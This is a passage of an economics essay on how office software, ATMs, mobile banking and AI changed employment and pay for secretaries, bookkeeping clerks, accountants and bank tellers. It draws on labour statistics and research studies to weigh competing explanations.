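Firms employed fewer office staff and became choosier about them. The best evidence on how the requirements changed comes from the eight million job advertisements that Dillender and Forsythe studied, though these cover office support generally, not only secretaries. According to the NBER summary, they sorted the software named in the advertisements into 69 categories, so that Excel and Quattro Pro both counted as spreadsheets. They treated each firm's branches in different areas as separate employers. Then they took about a million advertisements from 2007 and 2010 that named no software and followed what the same employers asked for later.

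Education requirements rose substantially in the year an employer first asked for software skills and in the two years after. Forsythe told the University of Illinois news bureau that employers also wanted more experience and more "cognitive skills", and that they needed fewer workers to complete the same tasks.

It is harder to say that the software caused this. Employers had started asking for more education in the years before they adopted it, so some were probably upgrading their office jobs anyway. Unemployment was also high in these years, after the recession, so employers could ask for a degree and expect to find someone who had one. Job advertisements also show only what employers wanted, not whom they hired.

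Dillender and Forsythe also compared local labour markets with more and less exposure to the new software. Where exposure was greater, demand was lower for office workers without degrees, including the women for whom secretarial work had been a good job. College-educated women in office support gained over 3% in pay on average, and the pay advantage of graduates over non-graduates in similar office jobs widened by about 5%. Overall local employment and wages rose slightly.

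The association's surveys fit this. In 2005 its members had most commonly attended college without finishing a degree, and in 2015 they most commonly had a bachelor's. An assistant's duties could now also include budgeting and project management. Not every secretary welcomed such duties. Farmer's report for the Butler Cox Foundation (1984) had noted that secretaries adapted less well to unfamiliar analytical work than to new tools for their old tasks. Wider duties could also mean overwork. In a survey reported in Management-Issues' *End of the line for the traditional secretary*, a third of secretaries were working longer hours than two years before because of extra tasks, including finding new staff. They typically claimed to be working an extra day a week unpaid.

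### Assistants in 2026

Some of the work has come back in other forms, including jobs for assistants abroad. Oana Manolache, who runs Sequel.io, a US company that sells webinar software, has an executive assistant, Stephanie Martinez, who works from El Salvador. Martinez handles most of the invoices and billing, prepares meetings and keeps track of the executives' relationships with outsiders. Viva Talent trains assistants in Latin America and matches them mainly with US technology companies. American statistics don't count Martinez, so they don't show her work as a return of secretarial jobs. It is unclear how many assistants work this way. The arrangement makes sense on Sassone's arithmetic, since a cheaper assistant makes more of a manager's tasks worth handing over. It also depends on the technology that removed so many secretaries, because a boss who keeps her calendar and files online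 can share them with someone in another country.

Another is the executive assistant as a recognised senior job. The profession now has a Global Skills Matrix, which sorts assistants' work into levels, and according to Executive Support Magazine, recruiters from Britain to Australia have included it in their job advertisements. Assistants can use it to argue for better pay and titles, but it doesn't create posts, and there is no sign in the employment figures that growth in senior assistants has made up for the loss of ordinary ones.

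The assistants Savage interviewed in 2026 were using AI for much of their remaining routine work. Copilot and ChatGPT now take meeting notes for Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University, which leaves her free to take part. She says work that used to take hours now takes her under five minutes. Members of the American Society of Administrative Professionals said in a video call that they used AI to design flyers, find restaurants for executives' events and draft standard procedures. Martinez had AI search all of the company's correspondence with customers for people likely to write a good review, then draft the emails asking them to.

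Almost everyone quoted has a reason to be cheerful about AI. They are assistants who took to it early, people who sell training in it and an employer who has written that she will fire anyone who doesn't use it. Even so, some of the assistants on the call worried about data security. Melissa Peoples, who coaches executive assistants, said that many are interested but have no time to learn, and that much depends on the boss. Some executives encourage their assistants to experiment, while others tell them they aren't clever enough to be in the room and should fetch the coffee.

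### Extinction or comeback

Forked Lightning predicts that AI will eliminate the jobs of administrative assistants and financial clerks, though it may take half a century. It argues that these jobs exist to make information cheaper to store and pass on. Once AI brings that cost nearly to zero, there is no reason to pay people for the work, just as most farm work disappeared once machines could do the physical labour. A reader commented that the old-fashioned secretary, the "keeper of secrets", would come back, because secretarial schools had always taught far more than typing. Manolache similarly thinks, with her own assistant in mind, that AI might replace the traditional assistant but not what the job has become.

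The two predictions rest on different views of what a secretary is for. If the job is to move information, the forecast of extinction follows fairly directly, and the record since 1980 supports it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributes the decline to technology that lets fewer people do the work. But if an executive needs someone discreet who knows which calls to return, making information easier to get doesn't replace the secretary, and may even give her more to sift. Only secretaries who worked closely with someone important ever had that role, so even a real revival of it might restore only a small part of the 1.4 million jobs lost since 2004.

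Dillender and Forsythe offered a third view in 2022, before ChatGPT. They expected office support to remain an important source of jobs for the foreseeable future, because firms that adopted new software still advertised for the traditional tasks. Their finding is a fair objection to predictions that the work will vanish soon, but it is based on software that somebody had to operate. In most of the 2026 examples, the assistant still gives the software its instructions, though the executive could learn to do that herself. Managers needed fewer secretaries after they learned to type, and fewer still after they learned to keep their own calendars.

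## Bookkeeping clerks: spreadsheets and accounting software

Bookkeeping clerks record an organisation's income and spending and check that the totals agree. They used to spend their days copying and adding figures, which a computer can do once someone has entered them. Computers therefore took over most of their work, whereas managers took over much of the secretary's. Accountants, who usually have a degree, prepare financial statements, examine other people's accounts and advise on what the figures mean. There is little evidence that the electronic spreadsheet caused the changes popularly attributed to it, a loss of 400,000 clerks' jobs and a gain of 600,000 for accountants, although both numbers are believable.

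### One changed figure

When books were kept on paper, a clerk wrote most numbers several times. When a customer paid $540, she entered the payment in a daily journal. She then copied it into the ledger twice, once in the cash account and once in the customer's own account, which was called posting. At the end of the month she added up every account and listed the balances in two columns, whose totals matched if she had copied everything correctly. If she had written $450 in the customer's account, the totals differed by $90, and she had to search the month's entries for the error.

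The spreadsheet was a separate document, used for reports and plans. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, by the economics writer Tim Harford, traces the name to the two-page spread of an open ledger. Here is a small invented spreadsheet for a shop that starts the year with $5,000 in cash. The owner has just raised her January sales forecast from $10,000 to $11,000.

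| | January | February | March | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10,000 → 11,000 | 12,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 → 34,000 |
| Cost of goods (60% of sales) | 6,000 → 6,600 | 7,200 | 6,600 | 19,800 → 20,400 |
| Wages and rent | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Profit | 1,000 → 1,400 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 4,200 → 4,600 |
| Cash at month's end | 6,000 → 6,400 | 7,800 → 8,200 | 9,200 → 9,600 | |

The new forecast changes eight other figures. In a plan for the whole year it would change 17, because every later month's cash depends on January's. The clerk then had to cross-add, checking that the monthly profits added up to the quarter's sales minus its costs. If the shop belonged to a chain, its sheet fed into a larger one at head office, and somebody had to correct that too.

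In *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, a radio report for NPR's Planet Money, Goldstein interviewed Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s. Sneider recalled that one small change meant taking out a large eraser and re-adding every column, which could take a day.

### What the software removed

Dan Bricklin, a former programmer, thought of an electronic spreadsheet in 1978 while watching a lecturer at Harvard Business School rub out and rewrite figures on a blackboard. He and his friend Bob Frankston put VisiCalc on sale for the Apple II in October 1979, and Sneider became its first registered owner. The user could type a formula where the paper sheet had only a result. In the shop's plan, the cell for January's cost of goods would be set to 60% of the cell above it, and all eight figures would change as soon as the shop's owner typed 11,000.

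Lotus 1-2-3 overtook VisiCalc within a few years, and by 1988 Microsoft Excel was among the programs challenging Lotus. The Journal of Accountancy credits Lotus, rather than VisiCalc, with letting accountants throw away their columnar pads, so most offices probably switched to spreadsheets later than 1979, when VisiCalc was released.

Firms keep their books with packaged accounting software, not spreadsheets. Harford notes that accounting programs existed long before VisiCalc. The clerk enters the $540 once, and the program updates both accounts, the balances and the reports. This prevents her from posting different amounts to the two accounts, but she can still choose the wrong account or enter the wrong amount.

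The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, updated in August 2026, lists the duties that remain. Clerks enter transactions into software, assign each one to an account, check the figures, and reconcile or report any differences. Many also handle payroll or chase overdue bills. Spreadsheets added some checking work, because one wrong formula can spoil a whole sheet. JP Morgan lost $6 billion partly because a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the bank's risks look half as large as they were.

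### 400,000 lost and 600,000 gained

Harford wrote that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. He credited both numbers to the Planet Money podcast but did not say which statistics it had used. According to WUSF's *Episode 606* (2017), the podcast's spreadsheet episode first ran in 2015, so the numbers probably compare 1980 with the years just before 2015. Goldstein's radio report makes the same argument without the numbers.

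Several counts of clerks can be used to check the loss. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) uses the 1980 census and a similar Census Bureau survey for 2018. Both count people, as does Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks*, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs. CareerPlanner's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* reprints the Bureau's figure for 2016.

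| Year | Bookkeeping clerks | Source and type of count |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,828,000 | Hunt and Hunt, people |
| 1980 | 1,620,000 | Autor and Thompson, people |
| 2014 | 1,240,000 | Data USA, people |
| 2016 | 1,730,500 | CareerPlanner, jobs |
| 2018 | 1,110,000 | Autor and Thompson, people |
| 2024 | 1,170,000 | Data USA, people |
| 2025 | 1,532,400 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, jobs |

Estimates of the change in the number of bookkeeping clerks between 1980 and the mid-2010s range from a gain of 110,000 to a loss of 590,000, depending on which figures are compared. The gain comes from comparing a count of people with a count of jobs, which is higher partly because it includes second jobs. Autor and Thompson's comparison is the best because it matches categories across the two years, and it shows a loss of 510,000 by 2018. A loss of 400,000 by the mid-2010s is therefore roughly right.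 The occupation has not recovered since, but it has lost a far smaller share of its workforce than typing did.

The gain in accountants is harder to check because Harford gives no starting figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* (2022) put the number of jobs at 1,449,800 in 2021, and the bureau's figure for 2024 was 1,579,800. A rise of 600,000 since 1980 is quite possible, but it is less impressive than it sounds because total employment also grew. The census found 97.6 million people at work in 1980, and the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) imply about 154 million jobs in 2015. An occupation with 1.1 million people in 1980 would have gained roughly 600,000 by growing at the same rate.

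The spreadsheet probably didn't cause the clerks' job losses. Recalculating a plan was often an accountant's own chore, as it was for Sneider. Clerks spent more of their time posting and totalling, and accounting software removed those tasks. The timing doesn't fit very well either, because the spreadsheet was already nearly forty years old in 2016, and the Bureau counted 198,000 clerk jobs lost between then and 2025. The Bureau attributed the losses to software innovations, and its 2016 edition singled out cloud computing, which lets firms keep their books in programs that run over the internet.

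The case for accountants is somewhat better. Goldstein argues that clients asked accountants more questions about the effects of hiring more people or cutting prices once spreadsheets made such questions easy to answer. This kind of growth in demand can offset automation. But his other examples are doctors working out anaesthesia, a casino deciding where to put its slot machines, and Bricklin's mother, a school principal, keeping track of students. These people used spreadsheets themselves, so some of the new demand for calculation created no work for accountants.

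Few clerks could have moved straight into the new accounting jobs. Accountants typically need a bachelor's degree, while clerks usually need only some college. The Bureau says that some clerks may become accountants with experience and more education. Accountants earn much more, with a median of $83,680 in 2025 compared with $50,670 for clerks. But clerks are now 49 on average, according to Data USA, and few people start a degree at that age. These figures don't show how many clerks became accountants. Young graduates probably filled most of the new posts, in which case the growth in accounting jobs did little for the clerks who had lost theirs.

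### The easier part or the harder part

Autor and Thompson found that hourly pay for the clerks who remained rose, after inflation, from $13.07 in 1980 to $18.17 in 2018. This fits poorly with Autor's earlier routine-task account, and they wrote their 2025 paper partly to explain why pay in routine jobs so often failed to fall as computers got cheaper.

The new model ranks all tasks on a single scale by the expertise they require. A worker can do any task up to her own level, and anybody can do the tasks at the bottom, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes. An occupation combines tasks from different points on the scale. Whoever takes the job must do all the tasks that a machine can't, so the hardest of these determines who can enter the occupation.

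Computers take over tasks that need expertise, starting with the easiest. Let *e* be a worker's expertise, *h* the hardest task in an occupation and *I* the level that computers have reached. She can do the job if

max(e, I) ≥ h.

That is, she qualifies if she is expert enough herself or if computers already do all the tasks that need expertise.

Suppose workers' expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and *h* is 0.4 for stock clerks, who keep track of a firm's goods, and 0.7 for accounting clerks. (These numbers are invented.) Without computers, 60% of workers could be stock clerks and 30% could be accounting clerks. When computers reach 0.5, anyone can be a stock clerk, but still only 30% can be accounting clerks.

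The same computer therefore affects the two jobs differently. It works out prices and keeps the running inventory for the stock clerk, leaving her to count, weigh and shelve. New people enter the occupation, and pay falls to the level of other unskilled work. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. The accounting clerk no longer does basic recording but still handles the problems that need judgement. She gets more of this valuable work done and has no new competitors, so her pay rises.

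The model requires leftover tasks to stay with the same occupation, but they don't always, as when managers took on typing and diary-keeping. The formal version also holds the number of accounting clerks constant while the number of stock clerks jumps. It can therefore explain why accounting clerks became fewer relative to stock clerks but not, on its own, why half a million accounting clerk jobs disappeared.

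### Measuring expertise with rare words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson estimated how much expertise each task takes from the words in official job descriptions. These came from the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1977) and its successor, O*NET (2018). Specialists tend to have their own vocabulary, so a description full of rare words that occur mainly in one subject probably describes expert work. For example, "luminance" is nearly a thousand times less common than "color".

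They scored each word with a teachers' frequency guide based on 60,000 text samples. Because a word like "mop" can be rare in print but easy, they adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. They then averaged the word scores for each task, and the task scores for each occupation.

Next they identified which tasks had changed. The two sources rarely describe the same task in the same words, so they used an OpenAI language model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for descriptions with similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in the same occupation in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had none in 1977. They set the cut-off for a close match after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. File clerks, for instance, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data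 into a computer.

They then compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations. A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise of an occupation's tasks was associated with about 18% higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5% lower employment. Losing easy tasks raised pay and losing hard ones lowered it, as the model implies. Clerical work had the largest increase in expertise of the twelve broad occupational groups they examined, which fits the rising requirements that Dillender and Forsythe found in job advertisements.

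Counting rare words is a crude way to measure skill. It works badly for executives, whose job descriptions consist of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Changes in expertise also explain only a few per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations, so many other factors affected pay.

To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. The calculated change predicted pay well, but it predicted employment only after they dropped four occupations with extreme losses, including telephone operators and office machine operators. They also had to exclude typists and bank tellers, because every task in those jobs was routine and removing them all would have left nothing to measure. The model therefore applies best to clerical jobs that kept a core of difficult work, such as bookkeeping.

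### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson's main illustration is the contrast between bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks. Pay is after inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

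The model predicts this contrast, but at least three other explanations for it are worth considering.

Firms may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The model assumes that when bookkeeping gets cheaper, firms buy so much more of it that their spending on it rises. But a firm needs only one set of books, and if software lets one clerk do the work of two, the firm has no use for a second set. Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that this is a plausible alternative. It explains the lost jobs more directly than a shortage of qualified clerks does, and the Bureau's statement that the same work now takes fewer employees supports it. But weaker demand alone should have reduced clerks' pay.

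Average pay could also have risen because the worst-paid clerks left. If firms stopped employing people who only posted figures and kept the bookkeepers who ran the whole ledger, the average would go up without anyone getting a raise. This must explain some of the increase, but it can't easily explain all of it. For departures alone to raise the average that far, the 31% who left would have had to earn about $6.40 an hour, half the occupation's average. (This calculation averages the logarithms of pay, as Autor and Thompson did.) Newcomers with more education may have raised the average further. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who did a job from changes in what it paid. Both seemed to matter, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell how much each did.

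Part of the contrast in the table may have little to do with computers, because women's pay rose faster than men's overall. In 1980 nine in ten bookkeeping clerks were women, and about two-thirds of stock clerks were men. Autor and Thompson's figures imply that women's average pay rose by about 40% between 1980 and 2018, much the same as bookkeepers' pay, while men's rose by about 16%. This difference can't explain the whole contrast, because clerical workers in general were also mostly women, and their pay rose by only about 16%.

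The growth in stock clerks is hard to attribute to computers. More warehouses and larger shops would have required more of them anyway, and the category may now include shelf-stackers whom the 1980 census counted elsewhere.

Saturated demand seems the best explanation for the lost bookkeeping jobs. The loss of easy tasks and of lower-paid clerks probably explains much of the higher pay. Thompson points out that employers can often manage a shrinking occupation through attrition. The Bureau expects the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 85,600, or 6%, between 2025 and 2035, but also expects 144,100 openings a year as people retire or change occupation. Employers could make the whole reduction by leaving about one vacancy in seventeen unfilled.

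### AI and the accountants

The number of accountants grew as earlier software spread, and they may have benefited from it. Newer software is now taking over some of their own routine work, while employers complain that they can't find enough accountants.

There is some evidence of a shortage of accountants. Employment of accountants and auditors in 2021 was 17% below its 2019 peak (Fortune, 2022). *The U.S. is short 340,000 accountants* (Constantz, 2024) linked the shortage to a run of mistakes in companies' earnings reports. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, the 340,000 is the fall in the number of accountants over five years, to 1.6 million, rather than a count of vacancies. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting's share of business graduates also fell, from 22% in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while finance's rose from 10%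 to 16%. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that time-saving software may have contributed to the shortage.

UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *AI and the accounting profession* (May 2026) summarises the largest recent study of AI in accounting, which covers about 6,800 public companies and 76 million job advertisements from 2014 to 2023. When a company hired one specialist with both AI and accounting skills, it typically posted about five fewer advertisements requiring accounting skills. Companies that used more AI in accounting filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and a typical company's audit cost $425,000 less. They did not have to correct their published accounts any more often.

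These are associations, and the cause could run the other way. A company that couldn't recruit accountants might have bought AI instead and stopped advertising. The study also covers the machine learning that preceded generative AI. Specialist AI jobs made up under 3% of the advertisements in each area of accounting. John Gallemore, one of the researchers, still expects the number of accountants to fall. He suggests a firm that once needed ten or twenty junior accountants might need only two to oversee the process.

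Murray (2025) describes a study of generative AI by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. Accountants who used it could support more clients and close the books faster, because it did repetitive tasks and flagged problems as they arose. This could increase or reduce the number of jobs, since an accountant who can serve more clients may bring in work that clients previously couldn't afford, or may take clients from a colleague.

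CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* reports that total employment at accounting firms grew by 8.8% between 2021 and 2025, but the number of accountants at those firms rose by only 1.2%, and the number of tax preparers fell by 8.6%. These figures are equally consistent with AI replacing accountants' work and with a shortage of accountants to hire.

In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI that does only the repetitive part of accounting should raise accountants' pay but not their numbers. AI that also handles the difficult judgements would let people without accounting degrees, including some bookkeeping clerks, do the job, and pay would fall. The studies so far mostly describe AI doing the repetitive part, but they cover older tools than accountants had by late 2026.

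The Bureau expects modest changes. It projects that the number of accountants will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, and that the number of bookkeeping clerks will fall by 6% by 2035. It says its allowances for new technology are generally conservative, and its record on clerks suggests they are too conservative. It expected bookkeeping clerks to lose 23,500 jobs between 2016 and 2026, but by 2025 they had lost more than eight times that number.

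## Bank tellers: cash machines, then mobile banking

Bookkeeping clerks lost jobs as software took over the easier part of their work. Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that grew despite automation. The United States had 495,000 tellers in 1980 and 608,000 in 2007, although banks had installed several hundred thousand cash machines (ATMs) in between. By 2025 the number of tellers had fallen to 339,200, a decline that many accounts leave out.

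### More machines and more tellers

Tellers cashed cheques, accepted deposits, recorded each transaction and counted the money in their drawers at the end of a shift. A cash machine could handle the most common requests, withdrawals and deposits. Conversable Economist, a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor, dates the first American machine to 1969, at a Long Island branch of Chemical Bank. According to Econlife (2015), another economics blog, there were 60,000 machines by 1985 and 352,000 by 2002. Over those 17 years the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

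*Toil and Technology* (2015), by the Boston University economist James Bessen, gave the explanation that most people now repeat. Bessen reported that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them, increasing the number of urban branches by 43%.

These figures imply that urban branches lost 7% of their teller jobs, since each branch had 65% as many tellers (13 instead of 20) and there were 1.43 times as many branches (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). The number of urban branches would have had to grow by 54% to prevent that loss. For the national total to hold steady, teller jobs must have grown elsewhere, such as in small towns or in credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers. If four in five tellers worked in urban branches in 1988, the number of other tellers had to grow by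 28% to make up the loss. A shift to part-time work could also have raised the number of jobs without adding hours.

National figures support the story better. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the number of bank offices rose 57%, from 57,227 in 1984 to 90,117 in 2008. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, reports a loss of roughly 20,000 branches after that, by 2023.

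| | Mid-1980s | 2007–08 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank offices | 57,000 | 90,000 | about 70,000 |
| Tellers | 500,000 | 608,000 | 341,000 |
| Tellers per office | 8.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

Until 2008 the number of tellers per office fell by 23%, and the new offices more than made up for it. After that, offices closed and the remaining ones employed fewer tellers. (The true ratios are a little lower, because some tellers work for credit unions, which the office counts leave out.)

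The table also casts doubt on Bessen's figures of 20 and 13. If the average urban branch had 13 tellers when the national average was about 7, urban branches could have been at most about half of all branches, even if the others had none. Bessen's figures may include all branch staff, not just tellers. Staffing per branch fell either way, but the exact numbers, which other writers often repeat, are less reliable than the trend.

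### Cheaper branches or freer banks

Bessen argues more broadly that automating part of a job can increase employment in it. If machines make a product cheaper to supply, customers may buy so much more of it that the firm needs more workers, even though each unit takes less labour. Economists call demand elastic when it responds this strongly to price. He often cites nineteenth-century weaving, where power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth and the number of weavers still grew, which means output rose more than fiftyfold.

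Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, looked for the same pattern across American occupations since 1980. The average level of computer use was associated with employment growth in an occupation about 1.7% a year faster than with no computer use. But most of this growth came at the expense of other occupations in the same industries, leaving a net effect of 0.45% a year. Demand doesn't always rise in response to automation, as bookkeeping showed.

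Bank branches multiplied partly because states, and then Congress, lifted laws that had prevented many from opening. In the mid-1970s only 14 states allowed statewide branching, and none admitted out-of-state banks. By 1990 all but five states allowed each practice, according to the Cato Institute, and in 1994 the federal Riegle–Neal Act extended branch banking nationwide. *Banks in Space* (Oberfield, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, 2024) found that large banks expanded rapidly in these decades, mostly by adding branches in new places. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) also treats deregulation as the main cause of that period's restructuring.

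The evidence favours deregulation as the main cause, at least until the mid-1990s. *Delivering Deposit Services* (1994), an article in the Richmond Fed's economics journal, found that cash machines had not brought the cost savings banks expected, although profits had risen slightly. Customers who could take out $20 at any hour may have made more withdrawals. If the machines weren't saving money, they can't have made new branches affordable. The new branches may also have caused some of the fall in staffing, because a bank that divides its customers among more branches needs fewer tellers in each.

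Cheaper staffing may have mattered more later, since banks installed most of their machines after the mid-1990s and a branch still had to be profitable once the law allowed it. *The Impact of Network Size on Bank Branch Performance*, a New York Fed paper, notes that the number of full-service branches kept growing from the early 1990s despite cash machines, internet banking and central call centres. Bessen's figures show that staffing per branch fell while branches multiplied, but they can't separate the effect of the machines from the effect of the law. In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Bessen cites deregulation as part of the reason bank employment surged up to the early 1980s.

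### Tellers who sell

Bessen also argued that tellers survived because their remaining tasks became more valuable once machines handled more of the cash. They got to know customers, especially owners of small businesses, and sold them loans and other profitable services as part of what banks called the "relationship banking team".

This probably happened at some banks, but official job descriptions and pay suggest that it changed the occupation less than Bessen implies. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, updated in August 2026, the duties are still mostly counting cash, accepting cheques and recording transactions. Tellers may recommend a product, but they refer interested customers to somebody else. The job normally requires a high school diploma and brief training. Autor and Thompson classed all of the job's tasks as routine.

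Tellers' median pay rose 12% during the boom, from $20,400 in 2002 to $22,920 in 2007, while prices rose about 15%. This suggests that selling had not made tellers more valuable. Pay grew faster than prices after the number of jobs began to fall. By 2025 the median was $43,030, about a fifth higher than in 2007 after inflation, though still below the $50,980 median for all workers. The remaining work may be more demanding, or banks may have cut their worst-paid tellers first. Pay for low-wage work in general also rose strongly after the pandemic.

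### The fall since 2007

The most consistent count of tellers is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. The table uses its editions for 2002, May 2004, May 2007, May 2011, May 2020 and May 2023. The 1970 figure comes from the University of Michigan's account of the cash machine, the 1980 figure from Hunt and Hunt's census data, and the 2025 figure from the Bureau's latest projections.

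| Year | Tellers |
|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 |
| 1980 | 495,000 |
| 2002 | 526,750 |
| 2004 | 552,860 |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2011 | 544,150 |
| 2020 | 423,570 |
| 2023 | 340,820 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |

The number of tellers has fallen 44% since 2007, the year with the highest of these counts. Tellers' share of total employment was already lower in 2007 than in 1980, because their number had grown 23% while total employment had grown by nearly half.

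For a while, household surveys gave a more favourable picture of teller employment. Bessen used them in 2016 to calculate that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown 2% a year since 2000. Employers reported similar growth up to 2007, but by 2011 they had only 3% more tellers than in 2002.

Mobile banking can't explain the start of the decline. Nearly a quarter of the jobs lost since 2007 had gone by May 2011, and those years included a banking crisis and a deep recession. Apple opened its App Store only in July 2008. That November AT&T, then the only American network selling the iPhone, began offering a banking app to the phone's users. Qualcomm's *AT&T and Firethorn Bring Mobile Banking to iPhone Customers* (2008) lists features such as showing balances, transferring money and paying bills, but not depositing cheques.

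Depositing cheques was one of the main reasons to visit a teller, but customers later began doing it by phone. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) traces this change to the Check 21 Act, a 2003 federal law that made it easier for banks to clear cheques from images instead of moving the paper. Customers could then deposit a cheque by photographing it at home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now gives mobile cheque deposit as an example of the online tools that reduce visits to tellers.

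The number of branches began to fall slightly later than the number of tellers. *The demise of branch banking* (2023), a study of 3,143 US counties over 26 years, reports that branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009 and had declined 12% by 2020. Closures outnumbered openings every year from 2010 and passed 4,000 in 2020. The study found that the changes were strongly associated with mergers and banks' financial weakness, as well as technology, so phones were not the only cause.

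### What an app does to a branch

It is hard to measure the effect of mobile banking by comparing banks that have an app with banks that don't, because well-run, growing banks are more likely to introduce an app early and would probably have behaved differently even without one. Koont (2023), in *The Digital Banking Revolution*, avoided this problem by using AT&T's early exclusive right to sell the iPhone. Apple had first approached Verizon, which turned it down, so the choice of network had nothing to do with banking.

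Some banks happened to have most of their customers in places with good AT&T coverage, where people could easily use an iPhone, while other banks' customers lived where Verizon was stronger. Koont collected the date of each US bank's first app and compared banks by their customers' AT&T coverage, controlling for overall mobile coverage. A bank whose markets all had AT&T coverage was 57% more likely to have an app in a given year than one whose markets had none. Koont could then estimate how apps affected banks using only the differences in adoption that came from AT&T coverage.

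Banks that introduced an app later made mortgage loans in 86% more counties, but the number of counties where they had branches did not change significantly. Within a given county, they closed 5.9% of their branches. Banks could thus expand without opening branches, whereas a generation earlier expansion had created teller jobs.

The 5.9% effect is modest. Applied to all 90,000 branches, it comes to about 5,300, roughly a quarter of the actual decline. The total effect of phones is probably larger, because Koont's data end in 2019, before the pandemic closures, and a comparison between banks can't capture a change in habits that affects all of them. Another weakness of the method is that the coverage figures date from 2015, after AT&T had lost its exclusive right, so they may partly reflect where the company chose to build later.

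Narayanan and colleagues looked at customers to explain which branches a bank closes. Their answer depends on how a branch makes money from deposits. In an invented example, two branches each hold $60 million in deposits and the market interest rate is 5%. Customers at the first ignore interest rates and accept 1%, so the bank earns the other 4%, or $2.4 million a year. Customers at the second would move their money for a better rate, so the bank has to pay them 4% and earns only $600,000. If each branch costs $1 million a year to run, the bank will want to close the second.

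Banks don't publish figures on how sensitive each branch's customers are to interest rates, so Narayanan and colleagues estimated this from the age, income, education and share ownership of people living nearby. In recent years banks closed about 5% of branches a year in the areas where people were most sensitive and under 2% where they were least sensitive. People in the sensitive areas were also more likely to bank online and, according to mobile-phone location data, visited branches less often. Local demand for loans made little difference. The pattern was stronger at large banks and became much stronger after the pandemic.

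This is good evidence about which branches close, although the study estimates profitability from the neighbourhood. The evidence is weaker on how many closures technology caused, because the study compares branches of the same bank in the same year. The 85% fall in branch numbers in the Netherlands suggests that the decline could go much further, though Narayanan and colleagues call that case extreme.

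### Video tellers and universal bankers

Tellers' jobs have not come back. The number of tellers fell by about 83,000 from 2020 to 2023 and barely changed from 2023 to 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to fall another 13%, to 294,500, by 2035. The Bureau still expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

Customers now do much of the work themselves. To deposit a cheque by phone, they photograph it and enter the amount, and software does most of the rest. Before mobile banking, customers also keyed in their own transactions at cash machines, but many still went to the branch.

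A few teller tasks have returned in other forms. Some banks have video kiosks, where a customer at a cash machine talks to a teller by webcam. One teller can serve several branches from a single location, and the Bureau expects the kiosks to reduce the number of tellers. Call-centre staff answer some of the questions that customers used to ask at the counter.

Some banks have also combined the teller's job with that of the employee who opens accounts and arranges loans, and call the new job "universal banker". It is close to the selling role Bessen described. American statistics have no separate category for universal bankers, so some people no longer counted as tellers may still be doing part of their old work under the new title. However, there are also about 20,000 fewer branches.

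### The ATM in arguments about AI

In June 2011 President Obama cited cash machines as an example of businesses learning to manage with fewer workers. The number of bank tellers had been falling for several years by then, so he was right about the direction, but cash machines were probably not the cause. Critics of his view could point to Bessen's figures, which showed that the number of tellers had held up before this decline.

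People still repeat the first half of the story. The Brookings article used it in October 2019, after well over 100,000 teller jobs had gone. CCIA, a technology trade association, uses it in an argument about AI, under the heading "The ATM Paradox: Labor-Saving Technology Created Jobs". Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a newspaper column from August 2026, repeats the 43% rise in urban branches and says that tellers became providers of financial services.

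Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, responds to the US vice president, J. D. Vance, who said in an interview that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them, and that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was created. The claim about tellers is true compared with 1970, when there were just under 300,000. But total employment has roughly doubled since then, and if the Bureau's projection is right, the number of tellers will fall back to about its 1970 level by 2035.

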